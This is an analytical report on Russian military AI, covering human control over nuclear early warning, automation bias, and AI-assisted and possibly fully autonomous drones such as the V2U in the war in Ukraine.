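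Su and colleagues doubt that any nuclear power's position is permanent. A state that wants to respond at machine speed has reason to use more AI, and its priorities may change. Stefanovich's forecast is a Russian example of this. Governments also have not defined which actions "human control" covers. Some may mean that a person must approve each step (a human in the loop), others that a person supervises and can intervene (a human on the loop). A Russian warning system that changes threat levels by itself while an operator may object looks closer to a human on the loop, even if a person must approve the launch order.

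Automation bias, the habit of uncritically accepting a machine's output, may be the most serious difficulty because it can defeat human control without anyone breaking a rule. Stefanovich worries that officers would remain at every stage but form their view of the situation entirely from the machine's output. The March 2022 detection can't show whether staff would resist this, because the equipment indicated a real launch and they evidently also thought it was real. A false alarm under time pressure would be a harder case, and there are too few nuclear crises on record to train either software or people on them.

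The consensus is reasonable evidence of what Russian specialists want now, but much weaker evidence of what the state would do if it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

### Shakirov's recommendations

The European Leadership Network published eight recommendations by Shakirov with his paper. One is for a glossary of AI terms, which he suggests creating by extending the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers already share. Karakayev's wording shows why this is needed, because if an interpreter translated "automated" as "automatic", his reassurance about human control would become a statement that Russia had given it up. A glossary could help identify where governments use the same phrase for different arrangements, though it would not make their claims verifiable.

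Shakirov also asks states to study how AI in auxiliary systems might affect critical ones. At a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop, however, one presenter described logistics and predictive maintenance as low-risk uses that should hardly affect stability or nuclear control (FAS, 2025). Saltini's view is closer to Shakirov's, warning that systems adjacent to nuclear command can influence escalation indirectly.

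Under the 2018 model, if a fault-prediction program wrongly reported that many launchers were about to fail, commanders in a crisis might believe that they could no longer retaliate, even though the program had no part in any launch decision. The presenter may be right about most maintenance software, but Shakirov argues that states should trace such connections before they rely on that judgement.

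Another recommendation is to examine whether the Soviet-American practice of not interfering with each other's means of verification could extend to AI in nuclear forces, for instance by putting some targets off limits to cyber attack. Ryabikhin had earlier proposed an agreement to protect command and warning systems. He believed isolation from the internet protected Russian nuclear command, but that early warning was "quite open to cyber-attack".

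Shakirov also wants states to list their worst fears about AI and analyse how to avoid each one, and to look for uses of AI that would make relations more stable. He suggests that they borrow safety auditing methods from more experienced fields and meet regularly with AI practitioners present. Protasov and colleagues, researchers at the Ministry of Defence, thought that AI might produce either a "universal" deterrence with complete stability or an illusion of superiority that made unintended escalation more likely.

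Shakirov's remaining recommendation is that states analyse how far conventional weapons with AI add to instability. Russian authors fear that drones with AI could attack nuclear forces or their command posts, and that swarms of American cruise missiles could approach at very low altitude and regroup in flight. Su and colleagues describe a similar danger in South Asia. In May 2025 India struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles that used AI for guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

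Russia has faced such attacks itself. Ukrainian long-range drones have struck two radars of its nuclear early warning system, and Standard quotes Postol's view that this brought the world to the brink of disaster. It is unclear whether those drones used AI. Blinding a warning radar is dangerous either way, because it leaves staff with less information for checking the machine's alarm.

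## Drones, ground robots and the gap between plans and capability

Shakirov has commented on the drone war as a whole only in two short Bluesky posts, both on 31 October 2025. In the first, he recommended an article by Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the General Staff from 2004 to 2008, and Ruslan Pukhov, who directs the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies in Moscow. He called the article the "most informed take from Russia so far" on drone warfare and summarised it as saying that drones really are revolutionising war and armed forces will have to adapt. In the second, he wrote that the power of states will depend much more on computing than on territory or resources, and that Russia "does and will continue to lag behind in this race".

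Only the praise is clearly Shakirov's own judgement. Baluyevsky and Pukhov make the same point about computing in *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), the English version that came out two months later. They also predict that Russia will fall behind the world's leaders in the medium term because it lacks competence, production capacity and a large enough market. But they think Russia has the resources to fix this if it acts quickly. Shakirov left that out, so his version is slightly gloomier. He gave no figures and did not say what the lag would mean for troops in Ukraine.

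Baluyevsky and Pukhov argue that drones and satellites make it nearly impossible to gather troops unnoticed, so both armies spread them thinly, and anything within dozens of kilometres of the front is at risk. Tanks lose much of their purpose because their crews fire at what they can see, while cheap drones can reach them from beyond sight. Baluyevsky and Pukhov attribute this change to small, cheap parts and to networks, above all the Starlink satellite internet service. They write that AI "will likely remain secondary for a long time", and argue that computing matters because satellites, sensors, networks and AI all need it.

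### Ground robots

Before the full-scale invasion, Russia had tested ground robots and put some, the remote-controlled guns at missile sites, into service. Those guns defend fixed positions, while a robot that advances with infantry has to cross broken ground and keep its radio link while the enemy jams it. Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues (2021) found in *Advanced military technology in Russia*, a Chatham House study, that Russia was using unmanned vehicles in its operations but was a long way from making aircraft and ground vehicles work together. They expected trials to help show whether ground robots could function alongside crewed units at all. Russian engineers had already gone to Syria with the troops to test new systems in combat.

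The war in Ukraine has made ground robots more attractive, because infantry in the open seldom escape drones. Baluyevsky and Pukhov cite DeepState, a Ukrainian information site, on a new Russian doctrine under which infantry use more ground robots and try to hand assaults over to machines. This account describes what Russian commanders want and gives no success rate. According to CSIS, Russia's prototype control systems mostly use unmanned vehicles as remote sensors or do one narrow job, and none can manage a large, mixed fleet. The weakness that Chatham House described in 2021 therefore seems to persist.

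### From a drone's camera to an artillery strike

Russian units have made more progress with software for a single task. Glaz ("Eye") and Groza ("Thunderstorm") are linked programs by an unknown developer. They probably date from 2023, and by August 2025 drone teams and artillery batteries used them routinely. A strike takes five steps:

1. The drone's operator, who has Glaz on the remote controller, places a crosshair on the target and marks it with one click.
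2. Glaz works out the target's coordinates from the drone's telemetry, the data it transmits about its own position and movement, and sends them to a teammate's tablet.
3. Groza, on the tablet, shows the target on a map and uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun.
4. The fire direction officer receives the range, direction and elevation and sends them to the gun crew.
5. When the first round lands, the operator moves the crosshair to the point of impact, and Groza converts the miss into a correction.

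Crews used to do this by manual orientation and voice reports. CSIS estimates that the software has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. A person finds the target, an officer passes on the firing data, and the programs do geometry and look up values in tables, so none of the five steps requires AI. Burenok's complaint about Russians who call any programmed control system AI would apply to anyone who counted this software as AI.

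Russian troops had earlier relied on civilian products. They planned routes and marked targets in AlpineQuest, an app for hikers, until a version with hidden spyware began to circulate in early 2025. They also streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it because they had nothing comparable.

Glaz and Groza connect a drone team to particular guns. Svod, which Belousov announced in August 2025, is supposed to give units across the front a shared picture of the battlefield. The ministry had been developing it since 2024 and planned field trials for autumn 2025, followed by mass production.

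The record of an earlier system with the same purpose is a reason for caution about Svod. Russia reportedly used its Unified Tactical-Level Control System in an exercise in 2016 and had begun producing it by 2018, but in the field its data links proved unreliable and it was vulnerable to jamming. CSIS can't tell whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of older projects. To succeed, Svod would need links that survive jamming and data formats that all units can read. CSIS would judge it more by whether Russian units start making decisions faster than by official announcements.

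In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in systems for managing drones. Ukraine's Delta system already combined information from drones, satellites and ground sensors, and used AI to find targets in video. CSIS blames Russia's delay more on organisation than on technology. The ministry relies on state institutes that are good at missiles and jamming equipment but are slow at software and still collect users' requirements largely through paper questionnaires.

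### How much of the drone war involves AI

Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, has said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of all fire missions and that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day. CSIS presents the 80 percent figure as a finding, even though it reflects well on Ishtuganov's own branch. Baluyevsky and Pukhov cite Russian statistics from early 2025 that attribute more than 70 percent of military casualties to drones, and Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) reports a similar Ukrainian estimate for losses on both sides. Fire missions and casualties are different measures, but the Russian and Ukrainian casualty estimates are close enough that it is hard to doubt that drones dominate the fighting.

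These figures count all drones, with or without AI. CSIS describes Russian unmanned systems as dependent on human control, with limited autonomy, so the share for drones that use AI is probably far below 80 percent.

All mass-produced versions of the Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, have basic homing software, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An operator chooses the target and locks on to it. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, but it can follow a moving shape that stands out from its background and steer the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

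Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, and about 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. Baluyevsky and Pukhov write that every month each side buys hundreds of thousands of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly through an onboard camera. Even if Russia bought only 200,000, its Molniya-2 launches would equal about 1 percent of those purchases. The comparison is loose because it sets launches against purchases and because other drones also have homing software. According to Sokolov, an unnamed defence industry source told TASS in August 2025 that all new models in the combat zone lock on to targets automatically. If that is true, the share of drones with this feature is rising, but the source did not say what proportion of drones are new models.

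Homing software also fails. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, Stepanenko (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of debris. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has since reported better guidance and hits on fast naval drones. But Ukrainian specialists who studied the naval footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's work than the software's.

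The Russian military rates its image and sound recognition at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, which means field-tested or close to it. It rates its text analysis at 1 to 3, the stage of early research, yet commanders spend more than 55 percent of their planning time drafting, presenting and approving documents. AI is thus much more mature for guiding weapons to their targets than for the staff work behind the decision support that ministers have promised.

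Swarms are even further from use. In 2021 the drone company Kronshtadt presented the Grom, a large drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Two years later it brought in another manufacturer to develop swarm software, and in 2024 the Grom was still in development. CSIS found no evidence that Kronshtadt's swarms had reached the front, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

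### Imported chips and fast adaptation

Analysts draw different lessons from this record. Sokolov stresses Russia's dependence on foreign hardware. In December 2025 a Russian company unveiled the Delta Sprut XL, which it called the country's most powerful AI platform. The machine uses Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200 accelerators, chips that export rules bar from Russia. Russian industry hopes to master 28-nanometre chips, a technology from 2011, by 2030. The leading AI chips now use a 3-nanometre process, which packs far more computing into the same space.

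Stepanenko concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. She also thought the Kremlin's efforts to control volunteer developers might stifle the people behind much of Russia's innovation. Bendett's doubts about the volunteers' drone totals are another reason to discount Russian announcements.

CSIS puts more weight on how quickly Russia adapts. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked in combat. Developers save effort by adapting foreign AI models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen. In August 2024 the ministry founded Rubicon, a drone centre whose operators fight and teach, carrying new tactics from one sector to another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) also found that Russia was good at copying Ukrainian inventions and spreading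 them through its forces, but that this brought no decisive breakthrough in 2025.

The disagreement is partly about definitions and timing. Stepanenko treats lock-on as a limited form of machine learning that still needs a human to pick the target, whereas CSIS counts it as AI. Her study came out before the Molniya launches of September 2025. The two sides largely agree on the basic facts. Sokolov accepts that Russia has fielded useful AI-capable weapons despite its lag, and CSIS documents the dependence on imports in more detail than he does.

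CSIS searched a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from recovered Russian weapons and identified 705 drone components that could support AI. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory units. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the components, but CSIS considers China the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia. Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues (2025) report in *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* that, according to Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, Chinese manufacturers also supply Russian drone developers with processor modules. The drones may not have run everything their processors could support.

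### Where a lag in computing matters

Russia can be weak in computing and still field effective drones, because running a neural network takes far less computing power than training a large one. Jamming cuts drones off from remote servers, so their software has to fit on a small onboard module. The V2U, the most autonomous Russian drone that CSIS describes, carries a single Nvidia Jetson Orin module. It reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available network for recognising objects. Engineers can train such a network on pictures of military targets with far less hardware than a large language model requires.

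Some ways of countering jamming do not require AI. When machine vision proved unreliable, both armies turned to drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt.

The lag matters more for tasks that cannot run on a drone's onboard computer, such as combining video from the whole front or training language models for staff work. Russia plans to increase its computing capacity nearly fourteenfold by 2030, from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion operations a second). Baluyevsky and Pukhov look further ahead, to global reconnaissance and missile defence networks that could undermine nuclear deterrence. If they are right, the lag may be a greater threat to Russia's nuclear forces than to its drone pilots. At the front, losing access to imported modules is a greater danger than the lag, because Russia cannot yet make equivalents.

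Large data centres are also easier to find and hit than modules scattered among thousands of drones. The Ukrainian commentator Dmytro Snegirov said Ukrainian drones seriously damaged three of the six data centres of Yandex, the Russian internet company, between 8 and 11 October 2026, and attacked one belonging to Sberbank on 14 October. Sberbank confirmed the attack but said its services kept running. In the Russian newspaper Vzglyad, Ilya Ukhov acknowledged strikes on data centres and praised Yandex's specialists for their repairs. CSIS expects the military to adapt language models from these two companies, so such strikes could eventually slow military projects, though it is unclear whether they have.

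### Who decides to fire

Alexander Osadchuk, who headed the ministry's directorate for innovative development, promised on television, probably in August 2023, that AI would never have the right to use weapons. "We will never be able to trust this to artificial intelligence," he said, according to TASS. He was willing to let it identify objects and advise on decisions. Glaz and Groza are consistent with that promise, as is the Molniya if an operator has chosen its target.

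The V2U drone probably does not need an operator's approval to strike. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have intervened. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved a strike after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. Stepanenko had already described what appears to be the same drone, which Russia was launching 30 to 50 times a day in tests. It reportedly selected its own targets and struck them without an operator's permission.

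The most alarming incident is weaker evidence of autonomy. In May 2025 seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the drones, but it happened before the versions without modems appeared, so an operator may have redirected them.

Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), writes that final decisions to engage still rest with a human commander. This is hard to reconcile with the later V2Us unless ordering the mission counts as the decision. Russia's position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons allows that reading. Russia says that humans must remain responsible for lethal force but that each state may choose how to exercise control, for instance through mission planning and the power to abort. If a drone has no link, its commander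 can plan the mission but cannot abort it. Mako also writes that the ministry's unpublished 2022 concept contains guidelines on human accountability, but it is unclear whether they allow a weapon like the V2U.

Human control does not guarantee lawful use either. Mako reports that Russian pilots have used fibre-optic drones to hunt civilians, even though these drones give the pilot a live picture and the ability to break off an attack until the last moment. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in the war in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than the year before.
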